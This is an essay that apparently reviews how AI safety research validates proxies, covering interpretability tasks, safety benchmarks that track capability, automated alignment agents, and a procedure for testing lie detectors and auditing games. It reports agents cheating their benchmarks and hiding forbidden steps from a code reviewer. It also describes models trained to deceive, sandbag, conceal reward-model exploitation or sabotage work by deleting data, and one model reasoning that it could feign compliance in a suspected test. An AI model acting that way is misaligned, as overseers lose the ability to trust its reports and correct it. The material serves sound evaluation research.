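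The same commenter argues that measurement has already redirected a whole field. In this account, early AI researchers were trying to understand cognition, but with deep learning, researchers put that aim on hold in favour of scores that were easier to read. The commenter admits that such an account is easy to fit to history afterwards. Others reply that most progress is incremental, and that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that now worries them.

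Task results may also favour the wrong methods. Working with a model's internals takes more effort than prompting it. If researchers keep only the methods that beat prompting, they will discard work that explained something about a model without improving a score. The DeepMind team replies that a task can test understanding. For example, researchers can try to find the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from acting deceptively. That is a good answer for explanations that already make predictions, but not for early theories that don't make any yet.

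### Keeping the test until the end

Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which ran the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5, relies less on tasks. According to Google DeepMind's description of his approach, which he helped with, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research, and he is wary of focusing on them too much.

One project that he supervised began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "assistant" persona is. The researchers spent a month or two without a clear goal before they found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the persona. They could define a task only after finding it, which was to test whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak without making it less capable. If they had started by looking for a task, the project might have made no progress.

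Researchers also have a statistical reason to keep a task until the end. If the researchers who worked on Sonnet 4.5 had searched for interventions that increased misbehaviour, they would probably have found some, whatever the model's real tendencies. The DeepMind essay calls optimising for that result "actively bad". The researchers could safely optimise the earlier step of suppressing awareness, as long as they didn't choose interventions by their effect on the rate of misbehaviour.

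This separation is hard to maintain. Many vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead to blackmail, and the essay treats this as a reason to explore further. But researchers who keep exploring until blackmail appears are selecting on the result.

The DeepMind team applies similar reasoning to its own work on whether models recognise people and places. Many methods can find a vector that makes a model answer "I don't know", so finding one proves little. The team trusts its own vector more because it found that vector without using refusals to answer in the search.

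A task that has guided a project provides weaker evidence about the project's results, just as a test set loses value when researchers design new methods around its scores. Researchers can address this by using one task to guide the work and saving another for the final check. The DeepMind team also thinks that Lindsey's approach would suit few other teams, because Lindsey's team has early access to new models, private training data and unusually good judgement about what to pursue.

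### The case for full understanding

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, defends the goal of completely understanding how neural networks work, which the DeepMind team gave up. Gao, who also led the reward-model experiments described earlier, gives two main reasons. First, a model's behaviour may not reveal whether it is scheming, but its internal mechanisms might. He compares behavioural experiments to finding a software bug by printing out a few values at a time, and mechanistic understanding to using a proper debugger. Second, future systems will probably differ a lot from current ones, and researchers who know why a safety method works have a better chance of knowing when it will stop working.

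Gao agrees that a field needs empirical feedback, but he would measure understanding directly. One test is to write an explanation of when a feature is active, predict its activations from the explanation alone, and replace the real values in the model with the predictions. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before. Another is to take a circuit, a small set of a model's components that is supposed to produce some behaviour, disable the rest of the model, and check whether the behaviour remains.

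Gao sees rapid progress by such measures. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. His team recently explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with circuits of about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

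Every existing technique still scores zero on the most demanding measures, so researchers have to use weaker ones. Gao considers this healthy because it leaves plenty of room for improvement. But it also means nobody has shown that a high score on the weaker measures leads to the understanding he wants. The DeepMind team made the same complaint about reconstruction error, and would judge Gao's approach by whether it helps with practical tasks.

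A commenter on Gao's essay argues that no person could hold all the details of a large model in mind, and that anyone who settles for partial understanding is not doing anything very different from the DeepMind team. Another commenter uses Goodhart's law to defend the ambitious aim, arguing that optimising against a probe's signal rewards the model for hiding what the probe reads. A developer who understood the cause of the behaviour could correct it directly, and that understanding might be harder to evade. If this is right, it is a strong argument for Gao's approach, but nobody yet understands large models well enough to do this.

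The two sides disagree more about what to measure than about measurement itself. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both essays, argues that each gets something right and misses something. It agrees with the pragmatic side that research must stay grounded in actual behaviour and data.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

A benchmark can seem relevant to safety and still measure something else. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. The title is their term for presenting gains in capability as progress on safety.

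They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of general ability, such as mathematics and reading comprehension, and put each benchmark on the same scale. They then found the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differed most, known as the first principal component. It accounted for 70.8% of the variation, and each model's value on it became its capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, with every benchmark scored so that higher meant safer:

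| Benchmark | Intended subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising systems on tasks that are hard to check | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Making decisions without discrimination | 0.33 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Refusing disguised harmful requests | −0.31 |
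| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP (biosecurity) | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the benchmarks of general ability had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks are closely correlated with capability. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a larger model, but a larger model would tend to score worse on sycophancy.

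A benchmark's formula can determine whether it has this problem. The Brier score, a common measure of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, is the average squared difference between confidence and outcome, so lower is better. It adds a penalty for poor calibration to a second part that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Suppose that model A is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence, while model B is right 90% of the time but always reports 70%. A is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. B is poorly calibrated but gets a better score of 0.13, made up of 0.04 for calibration and 0.09 for the second part. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure that kept only the calibration part had a correlation of 0.20.

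These results are a problem for the DeepMind team's way of judging a task, because researchers' intuitions about what success would show may be wrong. Ren and colleagues found that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks depended on capability. For example, researchers give similar reasons for studying misleading text puzzles and jailbreaks, but capability had a correlation of 0.82 with performance on one set of puzzles and a negative correlation with resistance to jailbreaks.

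A high correlation, however, may mean either that the benchmark measures capability under another name or that more capable models really are safer in that respect. Ren and colleagues recognise the second possibility, and advise safety researchers to work on problems that won't go away as models improve. A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since random scores would have a correlation of about zero. The figures are also imprecise. With 26 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.40, the cut-off for "low", would be compatible with true values from about 0 to 0.7. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because many of the models were closely related.

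The problem also depends on how people use a benchmark. The Brier score works for comparing two calibration methods on the same model, because the model's accuracy hardly changes. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will respect such limits. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions as a control for reading ability, and scores on those questions correlated with capability at 0.77. According to Ren and colleagues, Google DeepMind still reported them as a safety result.

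### Automated researchers that optimise benchmarks

AI agents can now do safety research, which allows much stronger optimisation of safety benchmarks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 that looked for ways to train ten kinds of bad behaviour out of small models. These included deception, sycophancy and power-seeking. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours and shared their results. They tested each method with about 30 minutes of training on one processor.

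For each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

The agents optimised the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five benchmarks, which favours methods that improve results on all of them. For example, a method with fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05 has a higher ordinary average than one with 0.5 on each (0.55 against 0.5), but a lower geometric mean (0.32 against 0.5).

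Chen and colleagues never showed the agents any test questions. They also kept one benchmark for each behaviour completely hidden, and rejected methods that significantly reduced a model's general ability. The best-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten behaviours. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods. They tested their choices with the auditing tool Petri, which they hadn't used to select any methods. The chosen methods did better than the untrained model on almost every behaviour and length of conversation, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

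When the agents optimised a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. This suggests that several measures from different sources can support much more optimisation than one. The study also followed the rule of using some measures to guide the search and saving others for the end.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for human researchers. This comparison overstates the agents' advantage because the 28 human researchers had up to eight hours to propose an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results, while the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores. Chen and colleagues don't treat the figures as a direct comparison. On three of the seven behaviours for which people submitted ideas, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on general ability.

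Chen and colleagues detected agents cheating to raise their scores in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, or about 38, and excluded those runs. Some agents resubmitted the same method in the hope that random variation would give it a higher score, which exploits the error behind regressional Goodhart. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the program that reviewed their code. That program used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed some cases.

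The agents also spent a week reducing all ten behaviours together in larger models. In those runs, they were optimising the Petri score, so good Petri results are weaker evidence than in the main experiment. In another trial, agents built on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model came close to the released model on the same ten behaviours, but this is only weak evidence about its alignment in other respects.

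The paper's title limits its claim to "well-characterized" failures, while the version on Anthropic's blog has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The blog version argues that this kind of research is fairly safe to automate because fixes are tested against an objective benchmark rather than judged by a fallible human. But fallible humans build the benchmarks, including MASK, which Chen and colleagues give as an example of a public benchmark for deception. Smith and colleagues had found that MASK can count role-play as lying, so an agent could improve a model's score on such a benchmark by making the model worse at fiction.

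Benchmarks also tend to cover failures that researchers already know about. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe. It has since added tests for the behaviours involved, including a hacking exercise that cannot be solved within the permitted limits. Automated researchers could optimise against those tests now, but not before the incidents.

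### What exactly is wrong with pursuing a proxy

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), thinks the common complaint that metrics distort people's values leaves the problem unclear. Every proxy omits something by definition, but people can still have good reasons to use one, such as when the real value is too complicated to measure. He asks when maximising a proxy leads to worse outcomes.

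Neth starts from a model that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell published in 2020. The world has several features that compete for limited resources, and the proxy includes only some of them. When the proxy is at its maximum, every feature it omits must be at its lowest possible level. If one were higher, someone could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase a feature that the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so it couldn't have been at its maximum.

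His numerical example is about happiness and beauty, but it also fits a group that builds lie detectors. Let *x* be the group's success at detecting lies that come with an admission, which is all the benchmark measures, and *y* its success at detecting other lies. The value of its work is *x* + *y*, and its budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, so each further gain in *x* or *y* costs more than the last.

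The highest value the group can reach is 6.64, at *x* = *y* = 3.32. Suppose it starts at *x* = *y* = 3, with a value of 6, and tries to raise its benchmark score. At first it can put unused resources into *x*, and the value rises to about 6.58. After that, it can raise *x* only by taking resources away from *y*. It ends with *x* = 4.25 and *y* = 0, and the value falls to 4.25. But a group that started at *x* = *y* = 2, with a value of 4, would end at the same point, slightly better off than when it started.

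Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell gave a condition under which maximising a proxy becomes as harmful as you like, provided that the omitted features can fall far enough. Neth objects that they may not be able to fall that far. The condition also excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can clearly do harm in such cases. He proposes two conditions of his own:

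- Minimal Balance: the best possible outcome keeps at least one omitted feature above its minimum. Maximising the proxy then always misses the best outcome.
- Actual Balance: some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and every possible outcome with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present. Maximising the proxy then leaves things worse than doing nothing.

Both groups in the example satisfy Minimal Balance, but only the one that started at 3 satisfies Actual Balance. Both end up about 2.4 units of value below the best outcome because they follow the benchmark to the end. Being able to measure the real value of their work instead would be worth up to that amount.

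On this account, an imperfect proxy does harm only when pursuing it takes resources away from things it omits. This is a serious concern for a research field with a fixed number of people. It matters less where work on the measured task also helps with the rest, for example when a tool built for one kind of lie works on others. The result also assumes that people maximise the proxy completely, whereas the DeepMind team wants researchers to use tasks as a check and replace any that stop tracking the goal.

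Neth agrees that changing the proxy can help. He defends people who reject a benchmark for intelligence once an AI system has passed it, since they may have learned what the benchmark left out. Using several proxies can also help, but they may all omit the same thing. His most practical suggestion is to stop optimising when things start to get worse, which, like early stopping in training, works only if someone can detect the decline.

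Neth's results describe where optimisation ends up but not how quickly it gets there, so a research group can't decide from them whether to stop using a benchmark after a month or after ten years.

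## How to test a proxy before trusting it

Researchers who can't observe the goal can't rely on stopping when results get worse, so they have to look for a proxy's weaknesses in other ways. They can rule out some bad proxies at the start with Google DeepMind's criterion that success on a task should change their beliefs about the goal. For the rest, the team recommends that researchers keep asking how the proxy could diverge from what they care about, what they would miss by looking only at this measure, and what happens when they test on a different distribution.

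These questions are a way of red-teaming a proxy, which means deliberately searching for cases where it scores well but the goal isn't met. The team recommends doing this regularly but doesn't specify who should do it, at what stage of a project, or how to notice that a proxy has stopped tracking the goal. The last omission is the most serious because researchers use a proxy when they can't observe the goal directly, so they can't easily check one against the other.

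No test can close that gap completely, but researchers can check for each known kind of failure:

| Step | Failure it can expose |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down the goal and the proxy separately | The score measures something other than the goal |
| 2. Build the cheapest method that could score well without meeting the goal | The test contains a shortcut |
| 3. Hold out whole categories and sources, and report every result | The method works only on familiar material |
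| 4. Have someone independent check the labels | The method learns the labellers' mistakes |
| 5. Change one named factor at a time | The result depends on a condition that never varied |
| 6. Compare with simple baselines and control interventions | The method adds nothing, or the intervention creates the effect |
| 7. Give the test to people who don't know the answer | Researchers find what they expect to find |
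| 8. Reserve a final set for one use, and decide beforehand what result would retire the proxy | The team has adapted to the test, or explains away a bad result |

A team can write down its goal and build the low-effort method before it starts the main work. People who gain nothing from a high score should check the labels, run the blinded tests and handle the final set. The team should repeat the whole procedure for each new generation of models, since the earlier results came from different systems.

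### Writing down the goal

Suppose a team wants to choose a lie detector using a benchmark of answers from language models, each labelled as a lie or as honest. The proxy is how well a detector's verdicts match the labels. The goal depends on how people will use the detector, and Cooney and colleagues describe two possibilities. Their "weak hope" is that a detector, combined with other tools, will help auditors find misbehaviour. Their "strong hope" is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes, such as whether it believes it has a hidden goal.

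A benchmark for the weak hope only has to contain models that misbehave, since it doesn't matter if the detector responds to misbehaviour in general. To test the strong hope, the benchmark's builders must show that each lying model believed the opposite of what it asserted.

The strong hope also requires much higher accuracy. Let *p* be the auditors' initial probability that a model is lying when it denies a hidden goal, *m* the share of lies the detector misses, and *s* the share of honest answers it passes. If the detector doesn't flag the denial, the probability becomes

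*pm* / (*pm* + (1 − *p*)*s*)

Suppose auditors think an answer has a 50% chance of being a lie, and a detector labels it honest. If the detector is right about 82% of lies and 82% of honest answers, the chance of a lie falls to 18%. To reach 5%, the auditors would need a detector that is right 95% of the time. Auditors who start at 20% would get to about 5% with the weaker detector, but they would have to justify starting at 20%. These calculations assume that the detector is as accurate on this model as it was on the benchmark.

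Benchmark builders often neglect construct validity, the link between a score and what it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a systematic review of 445 language-model benchmarks, reports widespread gaps in construct validity and proposes eight recommendations and a checklist. Google DeepMind also warns people who study a model's internals not to validate a finding purely in terms of their own tools. Finding a feature that appears to represent awareness of being tested is weaker evidence than finding that a vector made from test-related prompts increases blackmail.

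### Trying to cheat the test

A program can score well on a lie-detection benchmark by looking at the situation and ignoring the answer. In the data that Hopkins and colleagues collected, every model lied in more than 76% of sandbagging cases, while lie rates for sycophancy stayed below about 32%. If a benchmark had 100 cases of each at exactly those rates, a program that flagged every sandbagging case and passed every sycophancy case would catch 76 of the 108 lies and pass 68 of the 92 honest answers, for a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The benchmark's designers can fix this by including equal numbers of lies and honest answers within each setting, which reduces the program's score to 0.5.

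Other cues may remain. In the chess example from the same study, only the prompt that leads to a lie, not the one that leads to an honest answer, threatens the model with deletion. A program that searches prompts for threats could therefore do well. To remove this cue, the team would need lies and honest answers that models gave under the same threat.

Scoring rules can have loopholes too. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. An AI investigator questions a model, then submits ten guesses about its behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. Each behaviour appears in four models, so an investigator that had learned the list of 14 could submit the same ten for every model and succeed on 71% of them without asking a question, compared with 58%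 for the best tool in the study.

Nothing suggests that the investigator in the study knew the list of hidden behaviours. But the list is now public, and developers who tune an investigator on this benchmark could teach it the list by accident. If the rules allowed only one guess, guessing from the list without investigating would work for 7% of the models. It would also help to add models with no hidden behaviour and count false accusations.

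Sometimes the best fix is to limit what researchers may look at. The DeepMind team gives the example of preparing for an AI whose outputs people can't reliably judge. Researchers can simulate this by letting only a weaker model read a current model's outputs.

If the cheap method fails, the team has ruled out one shortcut, but someone else may think of a better one.

### Holding out whole categories

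To learn whether a lie detector works on new kinds of lie, a team has to keep whole categories and sources out of training. It should hold out closely related categories together. If Hopkins and colleagues had held out sandbagging at chess but trained on denials of drawing ability, their detector would have looked better at new kinds of lie than it was. The team should also report the result for every pair of training and test categories, because an average doesn't show which pairs work.

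Suppose the team compares a probe with a judge model. It sets both thresholds so that each flags 5% of honest answers, then measures how many lies of each type they catch when that type was absent from training:

| Type of lie | Caught by probe | Caught by judge |
|---|---|---|
| Factual lies under pressure | 90% | 75% |
| Sycophancy | 80% | 65% |
| Sandbagging | 40% | 60% |
| Hiding a trained behaviour | 10% | 50% |

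The overall catch rate is the average of these figures, weighted by how common each type is. If *π*ₖ is the share of lies of type *k* and *r*ₖ the catch rate for that type, the overall rate is Σ *π*ₖ*r*ₖ. The better detector depends on the mixture:

| Factual / sycophancy / sandbagging / trained | Probe | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| 50% / 30% / 15% / 5% | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| 25% / 25% / 25% / 25% | 55% | 62.5% |
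| 10% / 10% / 30% / 50% | 34% | 57% |

If the benchmark contains mostly factual lies because they are easy to collect, the team will choose the probe. But if the detector must find behaviour that a model learned to hide in training, the judge is much better. A team that doesn't know the mix of lies the detector will face can rely only on each detector's lowest figure, which is 10% for the probe and 50% for the judge. Even those figures don't cover types of lie that nobody has collected.

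### Checking the labels

Labelling errors affect scores in a predictable way if they are unrelated to the detector's own mistakes. Let *a* be the share of supposed lies that are really honest, and *b* the share of supposedly honest answers that are really lies. Then

measured balanced accuracy = 0.5 + (1 − *a* − *b*) × (true balanced accuracy − 0.5)

The errors can be large. In one setting, Hopkins and colleagues tested whether a model judges a message differently when it seems to be the model's own. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels for this setting, 46% proved unstable. If 46% of the supposed lies in a benchmark were honest and all its other labels were right, a perfect detector would score only 0.77.

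Random label errors pull every detector's score towards 0.5 by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. Systematic errors can change the ranking, because a detector can learn them. The people or models that check the labels should therefore be independent of both the original labellers and the detector. They should also check each category separately, because a low average error rate can hide one bad category. If someone checks 60 random labels in a category by hand and finds no mistakes, the team can be 95% confident that the error rate there is below 5%.

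It also helps to remove flawed questions before collecting lies. Cooney and colleagues had a language model filter out trivia questions with wrong or ambiguous answers, then asked other models to lie about the rest.

### Verified lies may be the easy ones

To label a false statement a lie, the builders of a lie-detection benchmark must show that the model believed otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. More careful labelling can't solve this problem, which Cooney and colleagues, crediting Smith and colleagues, call a form of circularity. The benchmark can include only lies that its builders' methods can expose in at least one setting, and those may be easier to detect in general.

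Suppose that 60 of a model's 100 lies leave a trace in its reasoning, and that the benchmark's builders can verify only those 60. A detector that catches 90% of the lies with a trace and 10% of the others will score 90% on the benchmark but catch only 58% of all the lies. Collecting thousands more lies in the same way wouldn't reveal the difference.

Cooney and colleagues describe three sources of evidence that a model holds a belief. Behavioural evidence comes from what the model writes or does, perhaps in another context. Internal evidence comes from its activations, but in practice researchers struggle to get enough reliable evidence of this kind. Researchers can also infer a belief from how they gave it to the model, for example if they put a fact in its system prompt.

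This last source avoids the circularity best, because researchers don't have to detect anything. It works less well for implausible claims, which a model may not accept just because they are in its prompt. It is also weaker when researchers use training instead of a prompt, because training may produce a habit without any belief. Researchers who trained one set of models to underperform wrote that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

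Researchers can also verify a model's belief with one kind of evidence and withhold that evidence from the detector. In Cooney and colleagues' model organisms, beliefs appear in the reasoning but not in the answers, so a detector given only the answers has no access to the evidence used to select the lies. But lies that one method can expose may also be easier for other methods to detect, and Cooney and colleagues call for research on the size of this effect.

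The circularity is a serious problem for the strong hope but much less so for the weak one. Auditors who only want to catch a model deleting files can check whether it deleted them, regardless of what it believed.

### Changing one factor at a time

A detector may depend on some condition that was the same in every test. To check, the team changes one factor, such as the model family, the language or how the model acquired its behaviour, and keeps everything else fixed. For example, Cooney's maths organism underperforms only on questions asked in English, so an audit in French would not reveal the problem.

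For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on conversations that demonstrate a behaviour and others on documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either examples of discreet answers or a stronger method that also penalises confessions. These choices produce four versions of each behaviour.

Results depended heavily on how the suspect model was trained. The most successful tool uses a second model to write varied passages for the suspect model to continue. With this tool, the investigator identified the behaviour of document-trained models in 86.6% of runs after the weaker confession training and 82.6% after the stronger. The tool helped only modestly on conversation-trained models, and the benefit largely disappeared after the stronger confession training.

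Similarly, tools that use a model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on document-trained models with the weaker confession training, but made almost no difference on conversation-trained models. A team that had tested only the document-trained models would have concluded that these tools help in general.

As Manheim warned, changing factors separately can miss their combined effects. AuditBench covers all four combinations of its two factors, so the researchers could see that stronger confession training reduced the best tool's performance far more on conversation-trained models than on document-trained ones.

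### Baselines and controls

Google DeepMind advises researchers to try prompting, steering, probes, prefill attacks and reading the chain of thought before anything more elaborate. AuditBench shows why comparing tools with a simple baseline matters. An investigator that could only chat with the models identified the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs. With simple extra tools, such as prefilling, it succeeded in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs. Without the baseline, someone might have reported that these tools uncover a third of hidden behaviours. Steering the models towards honesty reduced the success rate to 22.3%.

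Full investigations take a lot of resources, so Sheshadri and colleagues developed the tools in the same study with a quicker proxy, which measured how informative a tool's output was about the hidden behaviour. Some tools that scored well on this proxy didn't help the investigator, because it used them too little, couldn't tell useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a correct guess. A lie detector with a good benchmark score could fail to help auditors for the same reasons, so the team should also compare audits with and without it.

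Interventions need controls as well. When researchers suppress a model's awareness of being tested, they have to check that the intervention doesn't itself cause misbehaviour, as Anthropic tried to do with random features. Control questions can test a lie detector in a similar way. Cooney and colleagues took models that hid an assumption about the user's gender and asked them whether they knew the user's age or hair colour, about which they had no hidden assumption. A detector that flags an honest "no" to these questions is reacting to denials in general.

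### Tests on people who don't know the answer

Researchers who know what a model is hiding can easily read too much into their results. In 2025, Marks and colleagues avoided this in the hidden-goal experiment described earlier by running a blind "auditing game". Four teams investigated a model without being told that it had been trained to exploit flaws in reward models and to conceal this.

The model first learned from synthetic documents about 52 flaws in reward models, including a supposed preference for answers that recommend films. Further training taught it to exploit most of these flaws and hide its reasons. It also exploited the flaws left out of this training, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. Some of the investigators discovered this aim, and the methods they developed informed later audits of Anthropic's production models.

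The organisers could have checked beforehand for the text-search shortcut that Google DeepMind criticised. They could have asked someone to look for the goal using only a search for odd documents in the supplied data. If that had worked, they could have withheld the planted documents. Google DeepMind's criticism doesn't apply to solutions that relied on questioning the model or studying its internals without this data.

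Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model from Llama 3.3 70B and tried two techniques that had worked on the original. The first, which has the model continue a text about an assistant that behaves strangely, had revealed information about the original's flaws in 11.4% of samples. The second, which has the model write the user's next message, had done so in 1.2%. On the replica, both rates fell to nearly zero in 100 samples each. The first technique clearly failed, but the result is weak evidence about the second, because even at a rate of 1.2%, 100 samples would reveal nothing about 30% of the time.

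The replication also illustrates the value of blinding. The researchers found a feature that was active when the model exploited a flaw, but in the ordinary model it responds mainly to technical text, such as chemistry terms. They knew what they were looking for, and they acknowledge that the feature might not have helped a team that didn't.

Auditing games also need innocent models, because otherwise an auditor who always finds something suspicious would look successful. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested two innocent models alongside three versions of a Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts, and a human auditor had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly. Tossing a coin for each model would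 achieve this one time in 32. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the innocent models.

Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. Individual transcripts from the other two contained clear sabotage, but this evidence disappeared from the agent's summaries and average scores. If 20 of 2,100 transcripts score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average rises only to 2.08. The auditor found the evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

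These saboteurs had no training in concealment. Even so, one of them considered in its reasoning whether a suspicious request was a test, and noted that refusing might give it more freedom for real sabotage later. The auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, had more reason than usual to be suspicious because he knew that the five models might include saboteurs.

AI investigators can repeat the same auditing game because they can start each run without knowing the answer, whereas a person can play it only once. Sheshadri and colleagues ran their investigator 16 times on each AuditBench model with each set of tools. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an agent that found 7 of 10 behaviours implanted in test models. Another agent wrote its own behavioural tests, but about 12% of them did not measure what they were supposed to, so a team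 that uses such an agent still has to check them.

### A final set and a rule for giving up

A team can't use the benchmark that guided its work as the final check. It needs a test set that other people have collected from a new source, and it can use that set only once. Material used in development can easily end up in the final results. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 AuditBench models for developing their tools, but some of their published results include these models. For one behaviour that they used in development, they report 64 runs, 16 on each of its four models.

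The team should also decide in advance what result would make it abandon the benchmark. The benchmark has failed if detectors do much better on it than on the final set. A low score on the final set isn't enough, because a detector that catches 60% of lies on both is a poor detector whose performance the benchmark predicted correctly.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of lies on the benchmark, and the final set contains 100 lies. The team could agree to retire the benchmark if the detector catches fewer than 78 of them. If the detector's true catch rate on the new source is 70%, the team will retire the benchmark about 95% of the time. If the true rate is 85%, a drop the team might accept, they will retire it by mistake about 2% of the time.

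Without such a rule, a team that sees a result of 74 can always argue that the new source was unusual. A team that repairs the benchmark instead of retiring it needs a new final set, because the team has already learned from the old one.

### Combining imperfect proxies

If every available proxy has known weaknesses, researchers may hope that several together will be good enough. This depends on whether they fail on the same cases. If two detectors each miss 20% of lies and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, the share of lies that both miss is

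0.2² + *ρ* × 0.2 × 0.8

This is 4% if the misses are independent, 12% if the correlation is 0.5 and 20% if the detectors always miss the same lies.

Averaging benchmark scores has a similar limit. If *k* benchmarks have equally large errors and any two errors have correlation *ρ*, their average is as precise as the average of *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*) benchmarks with independent errors. At a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten benchmarks is only as precise as the average of about 1.8 independent ones, and adding more benchmarks can't raise that number above two.

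The detectors' errors can also be much less correlated on a benchmark than in use. Suppose two detectors each miss 10% of ordinary lies, independently of each other, and both miss every hidden lie, meaning one told by a model that never reveals its belief. On a benchmark of ordinary lies, only 1% get past both detectors. If one lie in ten in real use is hidden, 10.9% get past both, and adding more detectors that miss all hidden lies can't reduce this below 10%. Because of the circularity problem, the benchmark's builders may be unable to verify any hidden lies, and then they can't measure this correlation.

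Proxies that work in different ways are more likely to fail on different cases. In AuditBench, giving the investigator transcripts from the auditing tool Petri lowered its overall success rate from 35.5% to 30.9%. With the transcripts, it detected a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 when it could only chat, but its successes in detecting a hidden concern with animal welfare fell from 60 to 37. Auditors who used both approaches would be well placed to find either behaviour.

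More detectors also mean more false alarms. If each of ten detectors flags 1% of honest answers, and auditors investigate every answer that any detector flags, they may have to investigate up to 10% of honest answers.

### What the procedure can't test

All of these tests rely on models that researchers can study now. Cooney and colleagues point out that a capable model might recognise a test of lie detectors, tell easily detected lies during it, and save subtler ones for real use. Groups that build model organisms also have far less computing power and data than the developers of the most advanced models, so their organisms may be easier to catch than a model that learned to deceive during its original training.

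One partial remedy is to train model organisms directly against the detector. Researchers can easily measure whether a lie evades detection, so they can apply strong training pressure. But this training might also change what the organism believes, and researchers would then have to show again that its false statements are lies.

The procedure can also become a target. A team that needs to pass it may try only weak ways of cheating its own benchmark, or choose held-out categories that resemble the training data. Someone outside the team should therefore make these choices, ideally someone who gets credit for finding a failure.

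Sometimes there is no proxy worth testing. The DeepMind team thinks it is very important to detect deception in future models that might reason in lists of numbers instead of words. But it is so unsure what these models will be like that it doesn't think researchers can study the problem productively yet. In such cases, the team usually recommends waiting until AI has advanced further.
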